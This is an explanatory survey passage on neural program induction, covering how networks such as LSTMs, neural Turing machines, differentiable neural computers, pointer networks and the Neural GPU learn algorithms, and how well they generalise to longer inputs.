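# Neural program induction: how neural networks learn to execute algorithms

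## What it means for a neural network to learn an algorithm

Neural program induction is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to carry out a procedure, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list or finding the shortest route across a map. The network learns from examples instead of being given the procedure. An automatic method adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples, and the aim is for the network to give correct answers even on inputs larger than any in the training set. Researchers have studied how to infer programs from data since at least the 1960s, but work on doing it with deep neural networks began in earnest in 2014. Results since then range from a network that adds nine-digit numbers correctly most of the time to a small one that simulates other programs exactly.

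### Tables and rules

An algorithm is a finite rule that produces the correct output for every valid input, whatever the input's size. Column addition, for example, starts at the right, adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the units digit, carries the ten if there is one, and moves one column left. These instructions and the hundred single-digit sums they require fit on a card, and they work for numbers with three digits or three million. A learner could also get the right answers for short numbers by memorizing them, but a table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and does not cover 1,000 + 1.

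Neural networks are very good at fitting tables and filling the gaps between entries. But on the inputs a table covers, a network that has fitted it well gives the same outputs as one that has learned a working carry rule. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, reserve the term "true algorithm" for a solution that works on all conceivable inputs, including those that rarely appear in training. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient on networks that imitate textbook algorithms, calls the substitutes for a true algorithm "clever hacks".

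In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) state the distinction mathematically. Let ℓ(x, θ) be the error that a network with parameters θ makes on input x. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average of ℓ over inputs drawn from some distribution. Exact learning, a criterion they take from Angluin (1988), minimises the largest value of ℓ over all valid inputs. Because one wrong answer in a billion barely changes the average, a low average error on one or even several distributions does not guarantee a low maximum. György and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, answered fresh examples from the training distribution perfectly but fell to chance level on a different distribution of the same problem.

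### How the networks work

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. They start at random values. The trainer runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct ones. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each parameter: how much the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill,

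θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss and η the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times. The method needs slopes, so the operations inside the network must respond smoothly to small changes. Ordinary programs are full of operations that do not. An if-statement takes one branch or the other, and a slightly larger number in its condition usually changes nothing.

To handle inputs of varying length, a network needs to run for a varying number of steps. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with the same formula at each step. *COMS 4995 Lecture 8*, a university lecture by Zemel, gives the example of a single hidden unit that adds each new input to its previous value. For the inputs 2, −0.5, 1 and 1, it outputs 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and it would keep producing correct running totals indefinitely because all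 its weights equal exactly 1. If training had instead set the weight on the previous value to 0.99, the totals would still look almost right after five inputs, because the first input would count for 96% of its value. After a hundred inputs, the first input would count for only 37% of its value, and the total could be far off.

Repeated multiplication also disturbs the training itself, which has to pass slopes backwards through every step. In Zemel's one-unit case a weight of 0.9 shrinks the slope to about 0.005 over 50 steps, and a weight of 1.1 inflates it to about 117. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases the problem with a separate memory cell c. At each step the network computes three gates f, i and o, with entries between 0 and 1, and a candidate g, with entries between −1 and 1, all from the current input and the previous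 hidden state. It then sets

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g and hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and h is the new hidden state. The gate f controls how much old memory stays, i how much new material enters, and o how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. With f near 1 and i near 0 the cell holds a value almost unchanged over many steps, and slopes pass back through the addition without much shrinkage.

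An LSTM still has to squeeze everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Attention gets round that by keeping all the earlier items available. Each item has a key and a value, both lists of numbers; the network produces a query; the better a key matches the query, the more weight its value receives; and the result is the weighted average of the values. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, write the usual form as

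Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is their width, and softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

A weighted average can make a discrete choice learnable. Suppose three memory cells hold 4, 7 and 9, and the network should read the middle one. If it must pick exactly one cell, gradient descent has no slope to follow. If it instead weights the cells by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it reads 0.4 + 5.6 + 0.9 = 6.9, and gradient descent can increase the middle weight until the reading approaches 7. Replacing a choice among options with a weighted mixture of them is called a differentiable relaxation. The reading is only approximate, and although an error of 0.1 may not matter once, errors of that size can build up over a thousand readings.

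### Hidden programs and written programs

Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, explains the difference between program synthesis and program induction by imagining two black boxes that both take examples and then answer new inputs. In program synthesis, the box also displays the program it has found, which is explicit source code that fits a specification, such as a set of examples. In program induction, the box returns only answers, and the procedure stays inside the network. In Kant's illustration, Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and asks for the value at 10, and Bob answers 100. She can test him on 24, −6 or a very large number, and each right answer will raise her confidence without proving that he has the right rule. She would not need these tests if Bob had written down P(x) = x², because she could check the rule directly.

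Written programs have another advantage, which Chaudhuri emphasises in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*: a loop over a list handles lists of any length by construction. But source code is discrete, so gradient descent does not apply to it directly, and the number of candidate programs grows very fast with their size. Induction can use gradient descent, and neural networks cope better with imprecise inputs such as images, but induction does not produce a program that people can read and check.

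### How much the trainer reveals

Under input-output supervision, a network learning to add 57 and 68 is given only the two numbers and the answer, 125, so gradient descent has to find the carry with no intermediate steps to guide it. More detailed supervision also provides an expert's actions. The expert reads 7 and 8, writes 5, moves left, reads 5 and 6, and writes 2. These actions don't show the carry directly, but it can be inferred from the 2, because 5 and 6 alone would have given a 1.

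An execution trace is a record of the intermediate steps an algorithm takes on one input. The fullest traces also record each subroutine call and return, which gives the learner the program's structure as well as its behaviour. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, train on observed actions alone. They consider call-and-return records unrealistically strong help, but answers alone insufficient in general, since Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from them. More detailed records make learning easier, but to produce them the trainer must already have a working program or an expert.

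The order of the training examples also matters. A curriculum, which orders instances or tasks from easy to hard, can determine whether a network learns anything, even when the only supervision is the correct answers.

### Longer inputs and rare errors

Length generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs longer or larger than any in training. It is the usual test for a learned rule, because a lookup table cannot pass it. Dehghani and colleagues trained several networks on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 400. On the addition task, the LSTM got 8% of the characters right and no complete answers. Their own Universal Transformer, which applies the same attention block repeatedly, got 34% of the characters and 2% of the answers right. Transformers have since done better with the help of special input formats and written intermediate steps, but Papazov and colleagues still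 put their length generalisation in arithmetic at two to seven times the training length.

A network that passes tests on long random inputs may still not have learned the rule. Price and colleagues point out that when two random binary numbers are added, the chance of a carry running on for k places is 2⁻ᵏ. For 30 places that is about one in a billion, so a test of a million random 100-digit sums will most likely contain no such carry. They found networks that got more than 99% of long random sums entirely right but failed on sums with long carries. For someone who knows the school method, 0111…1 + 1 is no harder than any other sum. Structured tests are designed to include rare cases such as long carries, repeated digits and rows of leading zeros. They catch far more failures than random tests do, though only a proof can rule out every failure.

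### Reading programs one character at a time

*Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) tests how far a plain LSTM can get with only the correct outputs as supervision. The network read a short program in Python syntax and then produced the number the program would print, both one character at a time. One program sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times in a loop, adds 1500, and prints the result plus 7567. The correct output is 25011. At the start of training, the network has no information about what the characters mean, not even that + stands for addition. Consistently replacing each character with a different one would make the program unreadable to a person but the task no harder for the LSTM.

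A generator built the programs at random from addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignments, if-statements and loops. Two settings controlled the difficulty. Length set the number of digits in the numbers, and nesting set the number of times the generator could combine operations. Because an LSTM reads its input once with a fixed memory, Zaremba and Sutskever used only programs that can be evaluated in a single pass. They banned loops inside loops, and they capped one factor of each multiplication and the number of iterations of each loop at four times the length setting, or 16 for four-digit numbers.

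The network had two layers of 400 cells and about 2.5 million parameters. It proved hard to train, so they compared four training orders:

- The baseline used programs of the target difficulty throughout.
- The naive curriculum began with one-digit numbers and minimal nesting, and raised the difficulty whenever progress stalled.
- The mixed strategy drew a random length and nesting for every example.
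- The combined strategy took some examples from the naive curriculum and some from the mixed one.

The naive curriculum sometimes did worse than no curriculum at all. The combined strategy beat the baseline in every program setting, and it reached 99% accuracy on a separate task, adding two nine-digit numbers. Zaremba and Sutskever tentatively suggest that a network trained only on five-digit numbers may use all of its memory for them, so it must reorganise that memory when six-digit numbers are introduced. In their account, including hard examples throughout training prevents this.

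The 99% is the share of characters predicted correctly, not of whole answers, which is why chance level was 8.3%, or one in twelve possible output symbols. When scoring each digit, Zaremba and Sutskever also gave the network the correct earlier digits, a practice known as teacher forcing. They warn that the network would almost surely score lower if it had to generate the whole answer itself. If errors are independent, 99% accuracy per digit means that about 90% of ten-digit answers are entirely correct.

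*Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018) later reported that an LSTM got 66.1% of characters right on full programs, compared with 99.8% on addition. Dehghani and colleagues also tested full programs, using no curriculum and supplying no correct digits during the test. Their LSTM got 53% of characters right but only 12% of complete answers, while the Universal Transformer got 89% and 63%.

The sample outputs that Zaremba and Sutskever printed are more revealing than the averages. The network trained with the combined curriculum gave 5229 instead of 5259 for 5997 − 738, 119533 instead of 119613 for 13 × 9201, and 48009 instead of 48369 for a loop. Each answer has the right leading digits and last digit but is wrong in the middle. When the program only had to select a number from its text with an if-statement, the output was often perfect. The network seems to estimate the rough size of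 the answer and do some last-digit arithmetic without carrying reliably, although a few dozen samples cannot establish that.

Zaremba and Sutskever raised a similar concern about their own work. A network could add column by column and ignore the carries, or it could memorise all sums of two-digit blocks and add block by block. Neither procedure is correct addition, yet on long random decimal numbers the first gets about half of the digits right and the second nearly three-quarters. Zaremba and Sutskever did not know how heavily their network relied on such shortcuts. Their test programs were separate from the training programs but came from the same distribution, with the same lengths and nesting, so the experiment did not test length generalisation.

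The first question to ask in every later case is whether the procedure generalises to longer and less familiar inputs, and how thoroughly anyone tested it for failures. The second is how much supervision the network received, because a perfect score means less when the trainer has supplied most of the algorithm. The third is whether the method still works with larger programs, longer inputs and bigger models. Large language models now predict the output of far more varied code than the LSTM of 2014 did. More training could not have removed one of that LSTM's limits, because its computation grew only in proportion to the length of the text, and multiplying two long numbers takes more steps than that.

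## Reading, writing and pointing by attention: neural Turing machines and pointer networks

The LSTM in *Learning to Execute* used the same 800 memory cells to store everything it read and to compute. Adding memory would have meant enlarging the network, and an LSTM's parameter count grows with the square of its number of hidden units. A conventional computer separates memory from processing, so it can gain memory without changing its processor. In 2014 and 2015, several groups tried to do something similar with neural networks by attaching an external memory that the network reads and writes through attention. A related design, the pointer network, uses attention to choose its output.

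### The neural Turing machine

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a controller network to a memory matrix M. Each row of the matrix is a cell holding a short list of numbers; their experiments used 128 cells of 20 numbers each. At every step the controller receives an input and whatever it read from memory the step before. It produces an output, along with instructions for one or more heads, which do the reading and writing. A head does not pick one cell. It has a weighting w, with one non-negative number per cell and a total of 1, and it reads the weighted average

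r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i).

Writing combines an erase with an add. The controller produces an erase list e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add list a, and every cell changes in proportion to its weight:

M(i) ← M(i) ⊙ [1 − w(i)e] + w(i)a.

All of these operations are differentiable, so gradient descent can train the controller and its use of the memory together, using only inputs and correct outputs.

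Most of the design goes into computing w, which takes four steps. The controller produces a key k, and the machine compares the key with each cell by cosine similarity K, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A softmax turns the similarities into weights,

wᶜ(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)]),

and a larger key strength β puts more of the weight on the best match. A gate g between 0 and 1 then mixes these weights with the head's weighting from the previous step:

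wᵍ = g wᶜ + (1 − g) wₜ₋₁.

With g at 0, the head ignores the cells' contents and starts from where it last was. Next comes the shift. The controller spreads a total of 1 over the allowed moves, for example one cell back, none, and one cell forward, and the machine moves the weighting accordingly:

w̃(i) = Σⱼ wᵍ(j) s(i − j).

The last cell is next to the first, so the weighting can wrap round. Finally an exponent γ of at least 1 sharpens the result:

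w(i) = w̃(i)ᵞ / Σⱼ w̃(j)ᵞ.

Suppose three cells hold (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the key is (1, 0). The similarities are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 3, the weights are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and the head reads (0.948, 0.047), close to the first cell. With β = 1, it would read (0.575, 0.245), which resembles none of the three. On the next step, the controller sets g to 0 and gives a weight of 0.9 to moving one cell forward and 0.1 to staying put. The second cell receives 0.9 × 0.950 + 0.1 × 0.047 = 0.860, the first keeps 0.097 and the third gets 0.043. Sharpening with γ = 2 changes the weights to 0.013, 0.985 and 0.002, so the head reads (0.010, 0.985), almost exactly the second cell. If the head then writes (0.5, 0.5) there with a nearly complete erase, the cell becomes about (0.49, 0.51) and the other two hardly change.

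Sharpening matters because the blur from each shift accumulates. If every shift puts 80% of the weight on its target and 10% on each neighbour, the right cell has only 29% of the weight after ten shifts without sharpening.

Shifts are useful even though the head can find cells by their contents, because some procedures have to work whatever values the cells hold. Graves and colleagues give the example of multiplying x by y, where the procedure needs to find the two values by where they are stored. In their experiments, built-in movement by location proved essential for some forms of generalisation.

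### Copying from 20 items to 120

In the main test, copying, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors, then an end marker, and had to reproduce the sequence with no further input. Training sequences were 1 to 20 vectors long. An LSTM learned to copy up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but broke down soon beyond that length. The neural Turing machine copied test sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 vectors it made a few local errors and one serious error, when it output a vector twice and so pushed every later vector one place back. It could not copy more than 128 vectors, because the head would wrap round and overwrite the start of the sequence.

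Graves and colleagues also examined where the heads moved. As the input arrived, the write head stored each vector in a cell and moved to the next cell. At the end marker, the read head used content-based addressing to return to the starting cell, then read the same cells in order. A programmer would write the same loop, and these head movements are better evidence of a learned procedure than anything the LSTM in *Learning to Execute* produced. However, the evidence comes from individual example sequences rather than an error rate over thousands of long ones. The duplicated vector shows that the loop used approximate positions, so a single slip could spoil the rest of the answer.

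Results on other tasks were more mixed. In one, the machine had to repeat a sequence a given number of times. After training on up to ten repetitions, it could continue past ten but could not keep track of how many it had completed, and it produced the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. It received the number of repetitions as a single rescaled value, which probably does not generalize well outside the training range. In a recall task, the machine was given a list of items and had to output the one that followed a given item. After training on lists of up to six items, it was nearly perfect on lists of twelve.

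In the sorting task, each input contained 20 vectors with random priorities, and the network had to return the top 16 in order. It seems to have turned each priority into a memory position and then read the cells in order. This method works when priorities are spread evenly over a known range, as they were in training. It would presumably do worse with many nearly equal priorities, which an ordinary sorting routine can handle. Graves and colleagues report no test on longer lists.

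The design was also hard to reproduce. Four years later, a stable implementation still merited a conference paper, *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018).

### Stacks as a simpler memory

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, doubted that such simple problems needed so much machinery. They gave a small recurrent network a stack, a pile on which it can only add an item (push) or remove the top one (pop). The network produces a probability for each action, and the new top of the stack is the mixture

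sₜ[0] = a(push) σ(Dhₜ) + a(pop) sₜ₋₁[1],

where h is the hidden state, σ(Dh) the new value, and s[1] the value just under the top. The deeper positions move up or down in the same proportions. There is no key, gate or shift distribution, and the stack can grow as needed.

The training data was a stream of patterns, such as n letters a followed by n letters b, with no markers between them. Joulin and Mikolov trained the network on n below 20 and tested it on n up to 60. With ten stacks, it handled every length on four of the five counting patterns. On the fifth it handled 43.3% of lengths, which rose to 100% when they rounded the push and pop probabilities to definite choices at test time. Training had required the smooth mixture of actions, but keeping it at test time reduced accuracy. An LSTM also handled every length on three of the five patterns, and Joulin and Mikolov thought more tuning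 would let it solve the other two, so counting alone did not require a stack. The LSTM failed to generalise when it had to memorise a sequence and return it in reverse, a task that did require one.

They also trained it to add pairs of binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits in total, outputting the sum in reverse order to suit the stack. Some runs generalised to 60 digits, while others overfitted. In one network that generalised, two stacks held the numbers and another switched between two states to record the carry. "Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms" later used stack networks as a point of comparison.

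### The differentiable neural computer

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, replaced the neural Turing machine's way of moving through memory, in which they identified several faults. Blocks of stored data could overlap, and the machine could not free a cell it no longer needed. When the write head jumped, the machine also lost track of the order of what it wrote before and after the jump.

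Their differentiable neural computer, or DNC, drops the shift between neighbouring cells. Each cell instead has a usage number between 0 and 1. Writing raises it, the controller can lower it after a read, and the write head can ask for the least used cells. A separate matrix L keeps track of order: L[i, j] is close to 1 if the machine wrote to cell i directly after cell j. Multiplying a weighting by L therefore moves it to whatever the machine wrote next, and multiplying by the transpose Lᵀ moves it to whatever came before. At each step a read head uses a mixture of a lookup by content, a step forwards in writing order and a step backwards:

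w = π₁b + π₂c + π₃f,

where b, c and f are the backward, content and forward weightings and the three π sum to 1. Since none of this depends on a cell's position in the matrix, the trainer can enlarge the memory later without retraining.

The graph experiments tested whether the DNC could store a network of connections and then use it. The input was a list of triples in random order, such as "Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central". The DNC trained on random graphs, with a curriculum of increasing complexity, and then received part of the London Underground map, with 84 connections, without retraining. In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) give a typical question, which asks where you end up if you start at Bond Street and take the Central line for one stop, the Circle line for four and the Jubilee line for two. The answer is Bond Street. The DNC got 98.8% of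 such seven-step journeys right. The best LSTM that Graves and colleagues could find reached 37% on the easiest lesson of the same curriculum, after almost two million examples.

The scores were lower when the DNC had to find the route itself. It found a shortest route for 55.3% of the pairs of stations four steps apart. On an invented family tree, it answered 81.8% of questions about relationships four links long, such as who someone's maternal great-uncle is. Following directions takes a chain of lookups, which content addressing is well suited to, but finding a shortest route requires a search, in which the machine must keep track of several partial routes at once. An optimal planner also supplied some of the moves during training for the shortest-route task, and at each step the system allowed only connections that left the current station. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm a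 few lines long, always finds a shortest route.

The experiments used memories of up to 512 cells, but Graves and colleagues expected real data to require thousands or millions. Later variants refined the addressing and training but kept the basic design. *A brain-inspired memory transformation based differentiable neural computer for reasoning-based question answering* lists several of them.

### When the attention weights are the answer

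A weighted average is a poor output when the answer must be exactly one of the inputs. The weights already give that answer, which is the input with the largest weight.

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, built a network around this observation to avoid the need for a fixed output vocabulary. A network that produces a sequence normally picks each symbol from a list set in advance, such as the ten digits. When the task is to choose which of the input points comes next, the list is the input itself, so its length varies with the number of points. A network with ten outputs cannot select an eleventh point, so each problem size would require its own network. Predicting the coordinates of the next point instead does not help much, because the prediction may not match any input point, and Vinyals and colleagues expected such predictions to become less precise as sequences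 got longer.

A pointer network has two LSTMs. The encoder reads the points one by one and produces a state eⱼ for each. The decoder then writes the answer one item at a time, with a state dᵢ at item i. Every input position gets a score, and the softmax of the scores is the output:

uⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂dᵢ)

p(Cᵢ = j | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁, P) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ).

P is the set of input points and Cᵢ the position chosen at item i. The network learns v, W₁ and W₂, whose sizes don't depend on the number of points. The pointer network omits the next step of ordinary attention, which averages the encoder states with these weights and computes an output from the average. After each choice, the coordinates of the chosen point become the decoder's next input. Vinyals and colleagues came to this design after noticing that an ordinary attention network working on the same problem already attended to the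 correct points.

That problem was finding the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon that contains a given set of points, like a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. The training data were a million random point sets, each labeled with its correct hull. "Exact" in the table means the network listed every corner correctly.

| Network | Points in training | Points in test | Exact hulls | Area covered |
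|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 50 | 1.9% | failed |
| LSTM with attention | 50 | 50 | 38.9% | 99.7% |
| Pointer network | 50 | 50 | 72.6% | 99.9% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 50 | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 100 | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 200 | 22.1% | 99.9% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 500 | 1.3% | 99.2% |

The area figures leave out answers whose edges cross, and "failed" means that more than 1% of the answers did.

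### Why 99.9% of the area is not an algorithm

In the last four rows, the area scores suggest length generalisation by a factor of ten, but the exact-hull scores show that the procedure fails. Both columns describe the same answers, but small errors in a hull barely change its area. Suppose the network skips a corner that sticks out by 0.01 beyond a line 0.2 long, in a square of side 1. The lost triangle has an area of 0.001, about 0.1% of the square, so a network could leave out one such corner every time and still score 99.9%.

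Longer answers do not explain the collapse in accuracy either. The hull of random points in a square has few corners, about ten on average for 50 points and sixteen for 500. If errors at different corners were independent, 69.6% exact hulls at 50 points would mean that the network got each corner right about 96% of the time, and 1.3% at 500 points would mean about 76%. So individual choices got worse, as one would expect if the network had learned only roughly where hulls run and had more points just inside the hull to tell apart from its corners.

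An exact method does not become less accurate as the number of points grows. Gift wrapping, for example, starts from a corner and looks for the next point such that all the others lie on one side of the line through the two. The test is the same for 50 points as for 500. Vinyals and colleagues note that most of the network's errors involved points nearly in a line, which also cause errors in many conventional hull programs. Those programs fail because of rounding in the last decimal places, and such cases are rare in random data, but the network failed on most random sets of 200 points.

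Covering 99.9% of the hull's area is enough to draw the outline of a cloud of points, but if a program relies on every point being inside the hull, one missing corner makes the answer wrong.

Small errors are easier to see in a Delaunay triangulation, which joins points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The pointer network got 80.7% of triangulations entirely right with five points and 22.6% with ten. With 50 points it got none entirely right, and only 52.8% of the individual triangles were correct. In *Learning Geometric Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Self-attention and Domain Knowledge*, Lee, Choi and Kim (2021) judged this accuracy too low for practical use and added self-attention and built-in geometric constraints to improve it.

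### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, and no known method solves every instance exactly in time that grows moderately with the number of cities. Conventional methods therefore usually aim for approximate answers, so a network that also approximates competes with them on more equal terms. Vinyals and colleagues trained one pointer network on optimal tours of 5 to 20 cities and compared its average tour lengths with those of conventional methods, including the Christofides algorithm, which guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length.

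| Cities | Pointer network | Christofides | Weakest conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.88 | 3.85 | 4.24 |
| 25 | 4.30 | 4.24 | 4.71 |
| 30 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 5.11 |
| 40 | 5.91 | 5.23 | 5.82 |
| 50 | 7.66 | 5.79 | 6.46 |

At 25 and 30 cities, just past the training range, the network's tours were 1% to 3% longer than those of the Christofides algorithm. At 50 cities they were 32% longer, and longer than those of the weakest method. These results come from a search restricted to valid tours, because the network sometimes visited a city twice or left one out. Without that restriction, at least 10% of instances with more than 20 cities would have produced no valid tour.

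Finding exact tours took too much computation beyond about 20 cities, so the training examples for 50 cities came from approximate methods. A network trained on tours from the weakest method, which averaged 6.46 in length, produced tours averaging 6.42. A network trained on Christofides tours, which averaged 5.79, produced tours averaging 6.09. Neither network came close to the best available method.

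### From solved examples to rewards

Nobody needs the best tour to measure a given one, because adding up the distances is easy. Bello and colleagues used this in 2016 to train a pointer network by reinforcement learning, with no solved examples. The network samples a tour π, and the trainer computes its length L(π) and compares it with a baseline b, roughly the length to expect on that instance. Gradient descent then follows

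∇J = E[(L(π) − b) ∇ log p(π)],

which makes longer-than-expected tours less likely and shorter ones more likely. Lee and colleagues summarise the results as better than supervised training and nearly optimal for up to 100 cities. In 2019 Kool and colleagues replaced the LSTMs with a transformer. According to Vesselinova, Steinert and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs*, they did not aim to beat specialised travelling salesman programs. They wanted a method that could learn rules of thumb for many practical problems, where otherwise an expert must design new rules for each.

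Language processing took up pointers for a different reason. A summariser with a fixed vocabulary cannot write a surname that is missing from it, even if the surname appears in the article. The pointer-generator network of See, Liu and Manning (2017) therefore mixes a distribution over the vocabulary with the attention weights aᵢ over the words xᵢ of the source text:

p(word) = q p_vocab(word) + (1 − q) Σ aᵢ, summed over the positions i where xᵢ = word.

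The network learns to make q large when it should compose a word and small when it should copy one. Most current language models have no separate pointer. They split rare words into fragments that are in the vocabulary, and their ordinary attention layers learn to copy from earlier text.

### Learned routing in 2026

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts the pointer network as the first of 344 learned methods for routing problems. Researchers usually test these methods on cities scattered evenly at random, like the ones used in training, and often train a separate model for each size. Under those conditions the better methods come close to LKH-3, a leading conventional program that improves a tour by repeatedly exchanging its edges. Ba and colleagues instead used a single model per method, without extra tuning or search, on 228 travelling salesman instances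 with up to 100,000 cities, taken from real maps, circuit layouts and other standard collections.

The results were much less favourable. On instances of 1,000 to 10,000 cities, one baseline was random insertion, which adds cities in random order, putting each where it lengthens the tour least. It takes a twentieth of a second and gives tours 15.3% longer than the best known. Five of the ten learned methods that build a tour in one pass did worse. The best learned method overall, DRHG, repeatedly rebuilds parts of a tour and got within 1.5%, but took about 48 minutes per instance. LKH-3 got within 0.01% in under 11 minutes. Methods that received the distances between cities as an extra signal did generalise better than the rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city, so learning contributed something. But rules learned from evenly scattered cities often did not generalise to other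 layouts, much as the pointer network's did not generalise to 50 cities.

Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, combine solved examples with rewards. Their system, ResizeCO, first learns from solved small instances to produce a score for every possible connection between two cities. It then builds a route city by city, choosing each next city with probability

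p(next = j) = score(i, j) / Σₖ score(i, k),

where i is the current city and k runs over the unvisited ones. This is again a distribution over input positions, as in a pointer network, but the formula excludes repeat visits. In a second stage, the system trains on larger instances without solutions, using only the length of its routes as a reward. At the end, a conventional search by edge exchange removes remaining flaws.

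Given solved examples with 1,000 cities, ResizeCO found tours through 10,000 cities that were 2.05% longer than the reference, and took 34 seconds for the whole test set. The fastest setting of LKH-3 took 5.6 minutes but came within 0.09%, so the learned system is ahead only when a few minutes are too long to wait. It handles larger problems mainly because of its second stage. Removing that stage raised the excess length from 0.33% to 2.71% when going from 100 to 500 cities. Davidovitch and colleagues call this size generalisation, but it is not length generalisation in the strict sense, since the network has trained on unsolved instances of the target size.

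They also tested delivery problems, in which vehicles of limited capacity serve customers from a depot. With 10,000 customers, ResizeCO's routes were 0.1% shorter than the reference routes from HGS, a well-known genetic search program. But AILS-II, a newer conventional program, does better than HGS at that size. In tests by Ba and colleagues on instances with at least 10,000 customers, HGS's routes were 7.9% longer than the best known routes, while AILS-II's were 1.6% longer. On realistic instances of 7,000 to 15,000 customers, whose layouts differ from the random ones used in training, ResizeCO's routes were 8.6% longer than the reference routes.

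## The Neural GPU: multiplication learned from examples, and its hidden failures

A neural Turing machine works through its memory with a few heads, so the number of steps it takes grows in proportion to the length of the input. That is enough for copying a sequence or adding two numbers, but long multiplication of two d-digit numbers involves d² single-digit products. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network that updates its whole memory at every step, much as a graphics processor (GPU) performs many simple operations in parallel. It learned binary multiplication from questions and answers alone, and then multiplied numbers a hundred times longer than any in its training set. A year later, Neural GPUs failed on long carries in Price and colleagues' tests.

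### One rule for every cell

The memory is a grid 4 cells wide and n cells long, where n is the input length, and each cell holds a list of 24 numbers. At the start, the network looks up a learned list for each input symbol, writes these lists into the first column and sets all other cells to zero. It then updates the grid n times, with no further input, and reads one output symbol from each cell of the first column.

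The updates use convolution, which computes new numbers for each cell from the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, with the same weights everywhere:

(U ∗ s)[x, y, i] = Σ s[x + a, y + b, c] U[a, b, c, i].

Here s is the grid, a and b run over −1, 0 and 1, c runs over the 24 numbers in a cell, and positions beyond the edge count as zero. Gates similar to those of an LSTM control how much of the result replaces the old contents:

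s_new = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B),

u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′) and r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A cell keeps its contents unchanged where u is 1. The usual σ never reaches 1, so Kaiser and Sutskever stretched it slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1, which allows exact copying.

Each of the n steps applies two such updates in sequence, with separate weights. Each update has three sets of 3 × 3 × 24 × 24 = 5,184 weights, so the whole network has about 31,000 parameters. This number does not depend on n, because the network applies the same trained weights for more steps on longer inputs. Later puzzle-solving networks also run for longer on the same weights.

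### Multiplying with neighbours only

The network updates n positions along the grid at each of n steps, so its computation grows as n². Two 2,000-bit numbers and a multiplication sign make an input of 4,001 symbols, which requires about 16 million position updates, compared with the 4 million one-bit products needed by the school method. Having enough computation makes multiplication possible but does not guarantee that the network will learn it.

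Results from later designs with fewer operations are consistent with this argument. *Neural Shuffle-Exchange Networks* (2019) describes a network whose computation grows as n log n with input length n. The network added and sorted long inputs better than an improved Neural GPU, but its multiplication did not generalize to longer numbers. Its successor, described in *Residual Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Fast Processing of Long Sequences* (2020), beat the improved Neural GPU on every task except multiplication.

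To explain how cells that exchange information only with their neighbours can multiply, Kaiser and Sutskever point to cellular automata, grids of cells that each hold one of a few values and all update by the same local rule. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that any such automaton can be represented as a convolutional network. Atrubin's algorithm lets a cellular automaton multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

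Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, gives a simpler local rule. To multiply 5 by 7, write them in binary as 101 and 111, and put the product of digit i of the first and digit j of the second into row i, column j of a grid. At each step, every number outside the first column moves one cell down and one to the left. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the quotient to the cell below, and numbers arriving from the second column add to the result. The first column changes as follows, with the units digit on the left:

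| Step | First column |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 2 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 2 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 2 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

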